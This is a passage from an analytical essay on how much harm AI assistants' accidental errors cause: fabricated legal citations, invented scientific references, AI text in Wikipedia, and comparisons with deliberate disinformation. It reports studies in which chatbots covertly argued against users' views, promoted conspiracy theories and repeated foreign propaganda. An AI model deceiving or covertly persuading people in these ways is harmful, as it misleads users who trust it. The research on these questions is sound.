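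The case is one of the earliest in *AI Hallucination Cases*, Damien Charlotin's database of legal decisions. The database grew from 149 cases in June 2025 to 690 that December (eDiscovery Today, *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot*, 2025), then to 1,455 in May 2026 and 2,334 by late November (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). Most of the cases involve people representing themselves (Hicks, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, 2026).

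The total is still rising, but Robert reports that the number of new cases has begun to fall. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline mainly to better AI tools and says, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

The decline may be partly due to delays in adding cases to the database. The 2026 figures total 1,390, which leaves 944 cases from earlier years. The database held only 690 cases in mid-December 2025, so Charlotin probably added a couple of hundred older ones afterwards. The counts for the latest quarters may grow in the same way.

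Errors may also have become harder to spot. *A Ceaseless Struggle* (Calvert, 2026) quotes a US appeals court as observing in February that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or false statements of law. Anyone can find out that a case doesn't exist by searching for it, but someone has to read a real case to find out that it doesn't support a claim. A shift from invented cases to misdescribed ones would therefore lower the number of errors found even if the number made stayed the same.

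Recorded cases are very rare compared with all legal filings. American courts alone receive millions of new cases a year, and *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from Clio, which sells software to law firms, calls such errors "extraordinarily rare" as a percentage. But this comparison counts only the errors that courts caught, while the total includes many filings whose citations nobody checked. Charlotin includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material, apart from a few in which AI use was alleged but unconfirmed. If the other side notices a fake citation and the parties settle, there may be no decision to record. Bloomberg Law's *Paying Hidden ‘AI Tax’ May Help Lawyers Stop the Slop* (2025) argues that errors are probably far more common than reported, because nearly 70 percent of surveyed lawyers said they used AI for legal research. That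 figure makes undetected errors likely but doesn't show how many there are, since many lawyers check what AI gives them.

Changes in how carefully courts check citations can hide whether fake ones are becoming more or less common. Suppose people file 1,000 fake citations one year and courts catch 10 percent, or 100. The next year people file only 500, but judges are more alert and catch 30 percent. The recorded number would rise to 150. eDiscovery Today doubts that better detection explains the growth in 2025, because if it did, courts would also have found many more cases from 2023 and 2024. This argument is unconvincing because courts seldom go back to check the citations in old filings. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, also report growth each year, with more than 1,000 filings containing invented citations, but a count of known cases can't show whether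 the growth comes from more errors or more checking.

Detection may also depend on who makes the error. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, analysed 114 cases involving lawyers and found that they overwhelmingly worked alone or in small firms. Plaintiffs' lawyers were responsible for 56 percent of the cases and defendants' lawyers for 31 percent. Small firms may have less time to check, or fewer paid research tools. But a small firm suing a large company faces opponents who can afford to look up every citation, so its mistakes are more likely to be found.

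Experienced lawyers can make such mistakes too. A blog post, *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026), quotes a Guardian report that a senior British crown prosecutor cited an imaginary case to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the citation came from an AI response to an internet search. This case is more relevant to ordinary users than most in the database, because people who search the web often get an AI answer without asking for one.

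Part of an error can survive even after someone catches it. In *Leiske v. Kidd*, a Delaware dispute over legal fees, the defendants reported that the plaintiffs' brief contained invented quotations. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs' lawyers admitted using AI and filed a corrected version. It removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases, so the defendants had to object again.

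An invented case can also leave traces in legal databases, because judges often name it when they reject it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) discusses how these databases represent authorities that don't exist. A lawyer who reads the whole decision will see that the case is fake, but someone who sees only the citation might not. None of the counts measures how often later filings copied an invented case from an earlier one.

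### Invented references in scientific papers

Research papers give a better estimate of how common such errors are, because researchers can check every reference in a large collection, not only those that somebody questioned. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. They searched for each title in two large scholarly databases and, if they found no match, in Google Scholar. Even before ChatGPT, a small and fairly steady share of references had no match, because of typing errors or works missing from the databases. The researchers counted only the increase above that level as invented.

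| Collection | Invented share of references, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computing preprints) | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology preprints) | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social science and law preprints) | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (published, peer-reviewed papers) | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The rates range from about one reference in 480 to one in 50. If the trend continued through December, the four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of August's estimated total came from peer-reviewed papers. Fields in which authors appeared to use more AI for writing also had more invented references, which supports the view that AI caused most of the increase.

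Most of the affected papers contained only a few invented references among many real ones, as one would expect if researchers accepted most of an assistant's suggestions and missed the occasional false one. This makes the problem harder to see than if the invented references were concentrated in a few fraudulent papers.

Existing checks caught only a minority of invented references. Manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected had 4.5 times the rate of invented references found in accepted ones, but 78.8 percent of invented references still passed moderation. Zhao and colleagues also followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints to journal publication and estimate that 85.3 percent of the invented references remained in the published versions. If some of these were real works that the databases had missed, editors would have had no reason to remove them, so the share of truly invented references that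 remained would be lower.

The invented references share a bias toward prominent researchers, though their titles may all differ. The real researchers they credited had, on average, 58 percent more citations than those credited in comparable real references. These errors therefore don't cancel out in the distribution of scientific credit. Real references in the same papers also leaned toward prominent researchers, which suggests that AI recommendations may redirect attention even when every cited work exists.

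A paper's claim can be true even if the reference for it is invented. Readers who look up the reference will find nothing, which is annoying but not misleading. The harm is greater when readers don't look and assume the evidence exists. Counts of invented references also miss real papers cited for findings they don't contain, an error that a title search can't detect.

Naser warns that later authors may copy invented references and create chains of false attribution, but does not count how often this has happened. Zhao and colleagues' method would tend to miss such chains because they accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar consistently showed several papers citing the same title. This rule is sensible for obscure books and reports, but an invented reference that several authors had copied could also pass, so their estimate is least reliable for the errors that have spread the most.

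### AI text in Wikipedia

Errors in Wikipedia could spread further than those in court filings or research papers, because the public reads it and developers train models on it. *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (Brooks, Eggert and Peskoff, 2024) reports that detection software flagged over 5 percent of English articles created in August 2024 as AI-generated, at a setting chosen to flag only 1 percent of articles written before ChatGPT. Many of the flagged articles were self-promotional or favoured one side of a controversial topic.

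The 5 percent figure measures AI text, not false statements. An editor may use a chatbot to polish accurate sentences, or can invent a source without one. Detection software also misses AI text that someone has rewritten. The figure covers only new articles, which have far fewer readers than established ones, so the share of page views affected would be much smaller.

In 2025, English Wikipedia's editors adopted a rule allowing administrators to quickly delete unreviewed AI-generated articles. Signs that justify deletion include nonexistent references and phrases a chatbot addressed to its user. As in the courts, these signs make careless copying easier to catch than a plausible sentence citing a real source that doesn't support it. The Scots-language Wikipedia, where a teenager's mistakes lasted for years, shows that detection also depends on having enough knowledgeable readers. AI errors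 are therefore likely to last longest in articles on obscure subjects and in smaller languages, where models also have the least reliable text to learn from.

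## Accidental error compared with deliberate disinformation

A propagandist who plants a false sentence in Wikipedia will probably add others to support it and may resist attempts to remove it, while an editor who carelessly pastes one from a chatbot has less reason to do either. People therefore tend to assume that lies do more damage than accidents. Wachter and colleagues' argument supports the opposite view, because an assistant's mistakes can reach a very large audience that expects accurate answers. Nobody seems to have compared accidental and deliberate AI falsehoods directly, so the comparison depends on separate studies of each, and some points rest mostly on argument rather than evidence.

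| | Deliberate disinformation | Accidental error by an assistant | Support for the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | Pushes people toward a chosen belief | Often scattered, sometimes slanted | Evidence of particular slants, none on the overall balance |
| Targeting | The author can choose the audience | Reaches whoever asks | Evidence that tailoring a message adds little, otherwise argument |
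| Volume | A small share of what most people see | Probably millions of wrong answers an hour | Evidence for each, but no common measure |
| Trust in the source | Often an unfamiliar or imitation source | A tool people use to find things out | Indirect evidence |
| Ease of detection | A motive or a network can give it away | No motive to notice | Evidence that disclosing a motive helps, otherwise argument |
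| Correction at the source | The author doesn't want to correct it | The company usually does | A few examples |
| Effect per exposure | Large in persuasive conversations | Unclear | Strong evidence on persuasion, little on ordinary errors |

### Misleading vaccine headlines on Facebook

The closest precedent is a study of social media. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) compared rare falsehoods that strongly affected the people who saw them with misleading content that had a weaker effect but was much more common. They estimated how much each kind reduced Americans' intention to get a COVID-19 vaccine, defining impact as the combination of how many people see something and how much it affects those who do.

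They began with experiments on 18,725 people, using headlines from 130 stories about vaccines. False claims, such as that the vaccines contained microchips, lowered people's intention to get vaccinated by 1.5 percentage points. But the best predictor of a headline's effect was how strongly it suggested that the vaccine was harmful, whether or not the headline was true. The researchers then used machine learning and ratings from a separate group of people to predict the effect of 13,206 links that were popular on Facebook in the first three months of 2021, and multiplied each link's predicted effect by its number of views.

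Links that fact-checkers had flagged as misinformation received 8.7 million of the 2.7 billion views, or 0.3 percent. CIDRAP's *Truthful yet misleading Facebook posts drove COVID vaccine reluctance* reports that these links lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per US Facebook user. Unflagged vaccine-sceptical content lowered them by an estimated 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

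The flagged links were more persuasive per view than the sceptical ones. They had 8.7 million views among 233 million users, or about one view for every 27 people, so a loss of 0.05 points per user means a loss of roughly 1.3 points per view. To cause 46 times as much harm with a weaker effect per view, the sceptical links must have had more than 400 million views. A single Chicago Tribune headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after vaccination had 54.9 million, more than six times as many as all the flagged links combined. According to MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024), the article acknowledged that the cause of death was uncertain, but most people probably never read past the headline.

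The total effect is less certain than the ranking. The researchers tested only about 1 percent of the links and predicted the effects of the rest. They also measured intentions to get vaccinated rather than actual vaccinations, and their estimate that as many as 3 million more Americans might have been vaccinated without the sceptical content is exploratory. Multiplying by views assumes that a person's fifth alarming headline is as persuasive as the first. If people react less each time, the true ratio is below 46, but the estimate would have to be more than 46 times too high to reverse the ranking.

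This is good evidence for one step in the careless speech argument, that many weak exposures can have a larger total effect than a few strong ones. It doesn't show that accidental errors do more harm than lies, because the study sorted links by whether fact-checkers had flagged them, not by intent. Someone who shared the microchip story may have believed it, and an editor may have deliberately chosen an alarming headline to attract clicks.

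A more serious difference is that the sceptical links all pushed people in the same direction, because the researchers defined the category that way. An assistant's mistakes about vaccines could exaggerate the risks in one answer and understate them in another. Suppose an assistant answered 400 million questions about vaccines, 9 percent of the answers were wrong, and each wrong answer changed the reader's intention to vaccinate by one percentage point. If every error discouraged vaccination, average intention across 233 million people would fall by about 0.15 points. If 55 percent of errors discouraged it and 45 percent encouraged it, the fall would be about 0.015 points, less than a hundredth of the Facebook estimate. The 364 million correct answers would also affect readers, and many might encourage vaccination.

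Some errors are biased in one direction. For example, assistants favor prominent researchers when they invent references. But an assistant would need a strong, consistent slant on a popular question to have an effect like that of the Facebook headlines.

### What deliberate persuasion adds

Someone who wants to deceive can choose what to say, how to say it and who will hear it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how much some of these choices matter. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models. In the main condition, the model was instructed to change their minds. Typical effects were around 10 points on a 100-point agreement scale.

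Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people have worried about since the Cambridge Analytica scandal, added only 0.43 points of persuasion on average. Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence raised its effect from 8.3 to 10.6 points. Across strategies, each additional factual claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion. But the methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate, and nobody had to ask the models to lie. An assistant that packs its answers with supporting detail could therefore become more convincing and less reliable without anyone intending it.

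*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) tested AI against ordinary participants, winners of a persuasion tournament and elite debaters, including four world champions. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, an essay on this research, Tadepalli (2026) puts the AI's advantage over elite debaters and professional canvassers at about 5 points.

A model can also persuade people of things that are false. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued either for or against it. Both kinds of conversation changed beliefs substantially, and the researchers found no consistent advantage for the truth. Participants reported more trust in AI when the model had argued for the conspiracy than when it had argued against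 it.

The truth did have some advantages. Arguing against a conspiracy changed more people's minds by a large amount than arguing for one. It also improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards, while arguing for a conspiracy had little effect on their posts. Instructing the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. Developers can therefore remove much of a model's power to mislead deliberately by insisting on accuracy. This helps less with unintended errors, which usually occur when the model is already supposed to be accurate.

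People seem to resist persuasion by a machine less than persuasion by another person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants debated matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but some participants thought they were talking to a person. Those who knew it was AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, people had described AI as having fixed positions, so arguing with it presumably seemed pointless. The same reluctance could make people less likely to challenge an accidental error, but debating exercise is quite different from looking up a date, where few people would argue with any source.

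All of these conversations were meant to change someone's mind, whereas most accidental errors appear in answers that aren't meant to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that a conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message, and an AI Overview is much closer in format to the message.

Persuasion experiments also provide little evidence about the most obvious advantage of targeting, which is choosing who receives the falsehood. Someone trying to suppress votes could send a false registration deadline only to one party's supporters. When Claude gave deadlines that were too late in a Michigan district, the mistake could have affected supporters of either party. Such a mistake could keep people from voting without helping either candidate, unless one side's supporters relied on Claude more. But in the audits, assistants did worse in Hindi and more often failed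 to answer voting questions in Spanish, so some groups may be worse served even though nobody chose to mislead them.

### Eight weeks of covert argument

Most persuasion experiments pay people to have a conversation they might never have started. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion in conditions closer to ordinary use. The study randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an unmodified chatbot. The third also used an unmodified chatbot, but then had one openly persuasive conversation.

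Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. If the groups were equal in size, the sampling error for a simple comparison of two averages would be about 0.04 standard deviations, though adjusting for people's initial views would reduce it. The covert effect is therefore too small relative to the sampling error for its exact size to be meaningful.

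Part of the gap may reflect timing, since the effect of one conversation fades. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first experiment, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained after a month. But even 40 percent of the open conversation's effect would be about four times as large as the covert effect.

If two months of arguments that all pushed the same way barely changed people's opinions, scattered accidental errors should change them even less. This is probably true for political attitudes that people already hold. An assistant that sometimes overstates the cost of a policy and sometimes understates it is unlikely to change public support for that policy measurably.

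The result doesn't carry over so easily to factual beliefs. The chatbot argued only when the policy came up, so the effect may have been small mainly because people rarely discussed it. An accidental error often appears in the answer to a question someone has just asked. The covert chatbot also argued against a view that participants already held, while someone who asks when a museum opened usually has no view to defend. In the fact-checking experiment with an early ChatGPT, a wrong verdict on a true headline lowered belief in it by about 13 percentage points after a single exposure.

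A test of one attitude would also miss harm spread across many subjects. Suppose that over eight weeks an assistant gives someone a wrong dose, a wrong tax rule and a wrong bus time. None of these errors would change the person's view of economic policy, but the person would still be worse informed. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against one kind of cumulative harm, a gradual shift in political opinion, but provides little evidence about whether small factual mistakes accumulate.

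### Noticing and correcting the falsehood

A deceiver has a motive that others can expose. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports a test on 60 UK policy issues, chosen because AI had been especially persuasive on them in earlier research. Before chatting, some participants saw a card that disclosed the chatbot's aim and its exact instructions. This reduced persuasion by an estimated 2 points or more on every issue. A simple label had only a small effect.

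Less specific warnings can also help. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports two studies with 3,208 people. Before a political conversation, some participants learned that people can instruct language models to persuade and that the models may therefore give biased or selective information. The warning made them less susceptible to persuasion.

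Accidental errors don't come from hidden instructions that a company could disclose. The company can warn that its assistant makes mistakes, but the warning applies equally to every answer, so readers still have to work out which ones are wrong. In the screenshot experiment, labels giving the assistant's confidence made little difference to how people judged its answers. Accidental errors are also hard for investigators to find. Investigators can trace a propaganda campaign by looking for websites that share owners or repeat the same story, and several organisations keep databases of state-controlled media. No such list could cover accidental errors, because they can come from any assistant on any subject.

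A clumsy lie may still be harder to spot than an equally clumsy error, because a liar can make the story fit what the audience already believes. A model sometimes makes mistakes that no sensible liar would choose, such as naming a dead pope as the current one.

A clearer advantage of accidental errors is that the companies responsible have reason to correct them, whereas a propagandist does not. After NPR told Microsoft about searches for which Bing's AI summaries had failed to challenge foreign propaganda, those searches stopped producing a summary. Google said it had already updated some of its answers, and DuckDuckGo said it fixes answers that users report. But companies can fix only the errors they know about, and people who have already read a wrong answer usually won't hear that it has changed. Full Fact also found that some chatbots kept repeating misinformation after it had published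 corrections.

Corrections can work when they reach the people who need them. In Costello and colleagues' experiments, later corrections reversed the increase in conspiracy belief, but the participants had just talked with the chatbot and received the correction as part of the same research. When an AI assistant gives an ordinary wrong answer, the company and the reader may both be unaware that anyone needs a correction.

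### Propaganda that assistants repeat

When an assistant repeats a planted lie, as Google did with the hot-dog-eating championship, the lie still misleads people in the way its author intended, but it reaches the assistant's audience and perhaps gains some of the assistant's credibility. In principle, this could be worse than a lie on an obscure website or a random mistake.

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots with 57 prompts in 2024. They repeated Russian disinformation 32 percent of the time, according to Axios' *Leading chatbots are spreading Russian propaganda* (2024). One false story claimed that a Secret Service agent had found a wiretap at Donald Trump's Florida home. NewsGuard traced it to fake local newspapers for Flagstaff and Houston. The newspapers relied on a "leaked" recording, which the forensics expert Hany Farid concluded was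 AI-generated. Several chatbots cited these newspapers as evidence.

A year later, chatbots had largely gained web search and no longer declined to answer NewsGuard's questions. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reports that search improved some answers but that chatbots also became more likely to repeat falsehoods about breaking news. Some confused established publications with Russian imitations. A chatbot without search may have no information about a recent lie, while one with search can find both the lie and the article that debunks it and has to tell them apart.

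The test that NPR and NewsGuard ran in the summer of 2026 is more informative because it included ordinary search results. They started with 15 false narratives that China, Iran, Russia or their allies had spread since December 2025, and wrote two questions about each. One was neutral, such as whether an event had happened. The other assumed the falsehood was true, such as "Why did Ukraine bomb the monastery?", about a monastery that Russia had shelled. In mid-July, the researchers put the 30 questions to four search engines and six chatbots with web access.

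Huo reports that the chatbots debunked the falsehoods about three-quarters of the time. To compare them with search engines, NPR counted a chatbot answer as a failure only if nothing in it challenged the falsehood, and a search only if every relevant link on the first page of results repeated the falsehood. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that chatbots failed in 12 of 180 answers, or about 7 percent, and search engines on 18 of 120 pages, or 15 percent.

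This comparison may even overstate how well the search engines did. A page with nine links repeating the lie and one debunking it would pass, although a reader might open one of the nine. But chatbots also passed with answers that were largely misleading. Meta AI attributed a false claim about Ukrainian soldiers in France to the magazine Le Point, when the claim had actually appeared in a video impersonating the magazine. Meta AI mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation. NPR classed such answers as "muddled", and they probably account for most of the gap between the 7 percent that failed completely and the quarter or so that didn't debunk the falsehood.

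The search engines also included Yandex, which is Russian. If Yandex produced a large share of the 18 failures, the advantage of chatbots over Google would be smaller than it appears from the totals. The results are also less certain than 300 independent tests would be, because the questions covered only 15 narratives and one especially well-planted lie could cause several failures at once.

AI summaries above search results debunked most of the falsehoods, but they did worse than the links below them. Results varied widely by product. Google's AI Overviews appeared for 27 of the 30 questions and usually debunked the falsehood. Bing's summaries appeared for fewer than half and usually failed to debunk it, while DuckDuckGo's fell in between. Far more people use Google than Bing or DuckDuckGo, so the combined figure probably understates how well summaries work for a typical user.

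Google objected that the questions were rare and unlike normal searches. This is a fair objection to using the failure rates to estimate how many people were misled, since few people may ever ask why Ukraine bombed a particular monastery. The tools can still be compared with each other, because they all received the same questions. For people who encounter foreign propaganda and want to check it, asking a chatbot with web access seems at least as good as scanning the first page of search results.

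A planted lie is most likely to succeed where little reliable information contradicts it. Abu-Fadel reports research by Morgan Wack and others in which models rejected 93 percent of the false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76 percent of the rest. Fact-checkers may have chosen falsehoods easier to disprove, so their articles may not account for the whole difference. In the NPR test, Claude cited state-aligned sources more often in its failed answers than in its successful ones, which also suggests that poor sources caused some of the failures.

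Propaganda can influence assistants even if no one plants a particular story for them to find. Huo describes a study in *Nature* in which models gave more positive answers about China's government and leaders when researchers asked in Chinese than when they asked in English. The researchers found the same pattern for other countries with little media freedom. A government that controls what people publish in a language also shapes much of the text models learn that language from. The developer may not intend the resulting slant, but it consistently favours the government, so we can't assume the errors will offset one another, as accidental errors in different directions might.

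### Whether the sceptics' case covers assistants

Many researchers think that the public debate exaggerates the harm from misinformation. *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (Budak, Nyhan and colleagues, 2024) reviews the behavioural research and identifies three common misperceptions: that the average person sees a lot of false and inflammatory content, that algorithms are largely responsible, and that social media is a primary cause of wider problems such as polarisation. David Rothschild, who co-wrote the paper, told Undark (2024) that people who go to YouTube for baking videos very rarely end up on Nazi websites.

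Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, apply this view to generative AI. They argue that demand, more than supply, limits how much misinformation people consume. Anyone who wants false stories can already find plenty, so producing more will have little effect. A small group of very active people, who tend to be strong partisans or to distrust institutions, consumes most of the misinformation. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would not see an AI-written lie, however well made.

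Later evidence has mostly supported them on elections. Simon and Altay (2025), in *Don't Panic (Yet)*, conclude that the large effects predicted for the 2024 elections did not happen. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that chatbots can change minds in experiments but argues that getting people's attention is much harder. Tadepalli finds no evidence that persuasive AI has had comparable effects outside research settings. One likely reason, based on the covert persuasion experiment, is that people seldom volunteer for a long conversation with someone trying to change their politics.

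Scientific American, however, describes a vigorous debate among academics and cites another commentary in *Nature* arguing that online misinformation is an even bigger threat to democracy than people think. The Facebook study partly supports both sides. The flagged falsehoods reached so few people that they did little damage overall, as the sceptics would expect. But misleading stories from mainstream outlets reached many people and apparently discouraged vaccination, so we can't conclude that misleading information in general has little effect.

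Simon, Altay and Mercier explicitly left accidental AI errors out of their main argument. They expected such tools to mislead some people with poor online skills, but saw no "clear route" by which mistakes made in well-intentioned use would spread and seriously harm society. They wrote this in 2023, before Google showed AI Overviews to people who had not chosen to use a chatbot. An assistant can now give the same error separately to everyone who asks the same question, so the error can reach a large audience without spreading from person to person.

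Several of the sceptics' arguments are also weaker when applied to a source that people consult for information. Demand for misinformation may be limited, but people who get a wrong answer from an assistant usually wanted a correct one. The answer already has the user's attention, because the user asked for it. Strong partisanship makes people hard to talk out of their political views, but it does not stop them from believing the wrong opening date for a museum. Exposure is probably less concentrated than it is for fake news, since 58 percent of Pew's participants saw at least one AI summary in a month, although heavy users will still see more errors.

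Errors may also make up a larger share of what people read from assistants than misinformation does of their news. Simon, Altay and Mercier cite an estimate that misinformation is so rare that its appeal would have to grow 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news to outweigh it. This implies that people see roughly 20 to 100 reliable items for every misleading one. At the 9 percent error rate that Oumi measured, an assistant gives about ten right answers for every wrong one. The two ratios aren't strictly comparable, because a slightly wrong date is much less harmful than a fabricated news story.

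The sceptics' strongest point, that a large supply of falsehoods isn't evidence of a large effect, still applies. At 9 million wrong answers an hour, Google would produce more errors in one hour than flagged vaccine links had views on Facebook in three months. Those errors could still do less harm than the links if most concerned trivial matters.

Simon, Altay and Mercier also warn that their evidence comes mainly from wealthy democracies with many competing news outlets. They can't rule out larger effects elsewhere, whether negative or positive. Assistants could plausibly have either effect. In a country where the government controls the press, an assistant could give people access to accurate foreign reporting, but it could also repeat the government's account to people who have few other ways to check it.

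## How cumulative harm could be measured

Audits measure error rates, browsing records measure exposure and experiments measure uptake, but usually for different questions, people and years. Multiplying figures from these separate studies therefore gives only a rough idea of the total harm. For a better estimate, researchers would have to measure all three for the same topics and find out what people would have believed without the assistant.

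### The harm equation

For a single topic, the harm from an assistant's errors is

questions asked × error rate × uptake × severity.

Net harm is the sum of these products over all topics, minus the same sum for the sources people would otherwise have used. The Facebook study of vaccine headlines used a shorter version of this calculation, multiplying the number of views by the effect per view.

The rate of false beliefs should be calculated separately for each topic. Suppose people ask equally often about sport and medicine. An assistant gets 4 percent of the sports answers wrong, and readers believe a fifth of those errors. It gets 12 percent of the medical answers wrong, and readers believe four-fifths of those. On average, 5.2 percent of questions lead to a false belief. Multiplying the average error rate (8 percent) by the average share of errors that readers believe (50 percent) would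 give only 4 percent, because it doesn't account for the assistant making more mistakes where readers are less able to spot them.

An invented example shows how to compare an assistant with other sources. People ask an assistant 10 million questions on one topic, and it answers 8 percent of them wrongly. They believe 60 percent of the wrong answers, which results in 480,000 false beliefs. If a search engine would have given them wrong answers 6 percent of the time, and they would have believed half of those, it would have caused 300,000 false beliefs. The assistant's net effect is therefore 180,000 additional false beliefs. But if search would have been wrong 10 percent of the time, and people would still have believed half of its wrong answers, it would have caused 500,000 false beliefs. The assistant, with the same errors, would then have reduced the total by 20,000.

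| Change to the example | Net false beliefs |
|---|---|
| None | 180,000 |
| Twice as many questions | 360,000 |
| Assistant wrong 7% of the time, not 8% | 120,000 |
| People believe 50% of the assistant's errors, not 60% | 100,000 |
| People believe 80% of search's errors, not 50% | 0 |
| Search wrong 10% of the time, not 6% | −20,000 |

The number of questions affects the size of the result but can't turn net harm into net benefit. Halving either the error rate or uptake halves the number of false beliefs, so the two matter equally. Researchers know least about how often people would have picked up a false belief from another source, so that is the input most worth measuring. Audits have narrowed down assistants' error rates, but there are no comparable figures for errors or uptake in ordinary web searches on everyday subjects.

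Without an assistant, some people would have asked a friend, kept a belief they already held or never looked into the question, instead of using a search engine. Some of them would have ended up with no answer, and the equation doesn't count the benefit of the assistant helping them. Suppose that in the first version of the example, people take in 85 percent of the assistant's correct answers but would have taken in only 75 percent of the correct ones available through search, because some would have given up. The assistant would then mislead 180,000 more people, but 770,000 more would learn the right answer.

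Severity is the hardest input to quantify because there is no agreed way to convert lost money, missed votes and illness into one another. The same mistake can also be trivial for one reader and serious for another.

The weight given to each kind of error can decide whether an assistant appears to do harm or good. Suppose it causes 180,000 more false beliefs about museum dates than search would have, but 500 fewer about drug doses. It does net harm only if a wrong dose is less than 360 times as bad as a wrong museum date. Most people would probably put the ratio higher than 360, but they would disagree much more about how to weigh a missed vote. Separate totals for money, votes and health would be more informative than a single figure based on weights that few people accept.

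### What the equation leaves out

The equation includes the false belief but doesn't include any change in trust when someone discovers the mistake. Adding a term for trust would be difficult because people may say they trust a newspaper less and then read it more, as with the German quiz on fake images. Researchers would also have to decide how much of a fall in trust was justified.

It also treats the error rate as fixed, although assistants can affect the sources they depend on. *Safeguarding access to reliable information in the age of AI*, Şimşek's background paper for the Forum on Information and Democracy, describes a possible cycle in which AI summaries reduce visits to news sites, publishers can afford less original reporting, and assistants become less accurate because they have less good journalism to draw on. In the invented example, a rise in the assistant's error rate from 8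 to 9 percent would add 60,000 false beliefs, which an estimate based on this year's error rate would miss.

The best evidence on this kind of feedback is more mixed. *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem* (Zhang and Cui, 2026) compared how activity changed in two groups of Reddit communities after Google introduced AI Overviews. Google's ordinary results include both general communities and those marked as unsuitable for work, but AI Overviews can cite only the general ones. Relative to the other group, the general communities saw daily comments rise by 12.0 percent and the number of commenters rise by 12.4 percent, so the summaries seem to have encouraged people to contribute. But after Google introduced AI Mode, which lets users converse with the AI, the gains in posts based on personal experience largely disappeared.

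An increase in comments does not necessarily mean that the comments are more accurate, and the two groups of communities may have been changing for other reasons. The study does show that a source can gain or lose contributors depending on how a company designs its assistant, so an estimate made before AI Mode would have been out of date soon after its launch.

Finally, the equation counts only the people who asked the question, but they may repeat the answer to others. Suppose an assistant raises the share of its users who hold a false belief from 10 to 14 percent. Those users tell their friends, and the share among non-users rises from 10 to 12 percent. A study comparing the two groups would find a gap of 2 points, when the assistant's effect on users was 4 points, and would miss its effect on non-users.

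### Ambient and personal exposure

Wachter and colleagues compared careless speech to environmental damage. *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* (Parikh, McCormick and colleagues, 2026) takes the comparison further by borrowing methods from air pollution research. The paper is about AI's effects on health, but most of its points apply equally to AI's effects on knowledge.

Pollution researchers distinguish the concentration of a pollutant in shared air from the amount a particular person breathes in. Parikh and colleagues call the AI equivalents ambient and personal exposure. Personal exposure comes from choosing to use AI, such as asking a chatbot about a symptom. Ambient exposure comes from systems that affect people whether or not they use AI, such as the algorithms that rank search results or prioritize hospital patients. For public knowledge, ambient exposure would also include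 an assistant's error that someone reads in a newspaper or hears from a relative.

AI Overviews fall between personal and ambient exposure, because people choose to search but may not want an AI answer. Parikh and colleagues accept that some cases belong to both categories. The distinction is still useful because it shows why people who never open a chatbot are a poor control group. They have low personal exposure, but their ambient exposure may be almost as high as anyone else's.

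Parikh and colleagues compare short experiments on AI to studying diet by giving people one meal in a laboratory. The meal can show how the body responds to sugar, but not the effects of eating sugar for twenty years. Similarly, an experiment in which people read one wrong answer can show whether they believe it, but not whether years of mostly good answers make them stop checking.

Long studies have a different problem because the assistant changes while they are under way. For example, Google upgraded the model behind its overviews between Oumi's two tests, and a study spanning both tests would have averaged the effects of two quite different products. Assistants also adapt to each user, so two people who use the same chatbot every day don't receive the same treatment.

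Companies' records of their users can't replace surveys of the whole population, because they leave out people who don't use the product. Parikh and colleagues liken this to studying the effects of smoking with data only from cigarette buyers. They cite a survey of 1,163 American adults in which 57 percent used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. Among people without a high school diploma, 73 percent rarely or never used AI, compared with 41 percent of those with at least a bachelor's degree. Better-educated people also tend to score higher on knowledge tests, so a simple comparison of users and non-users could make assistants look beneficial even if they had no effect.

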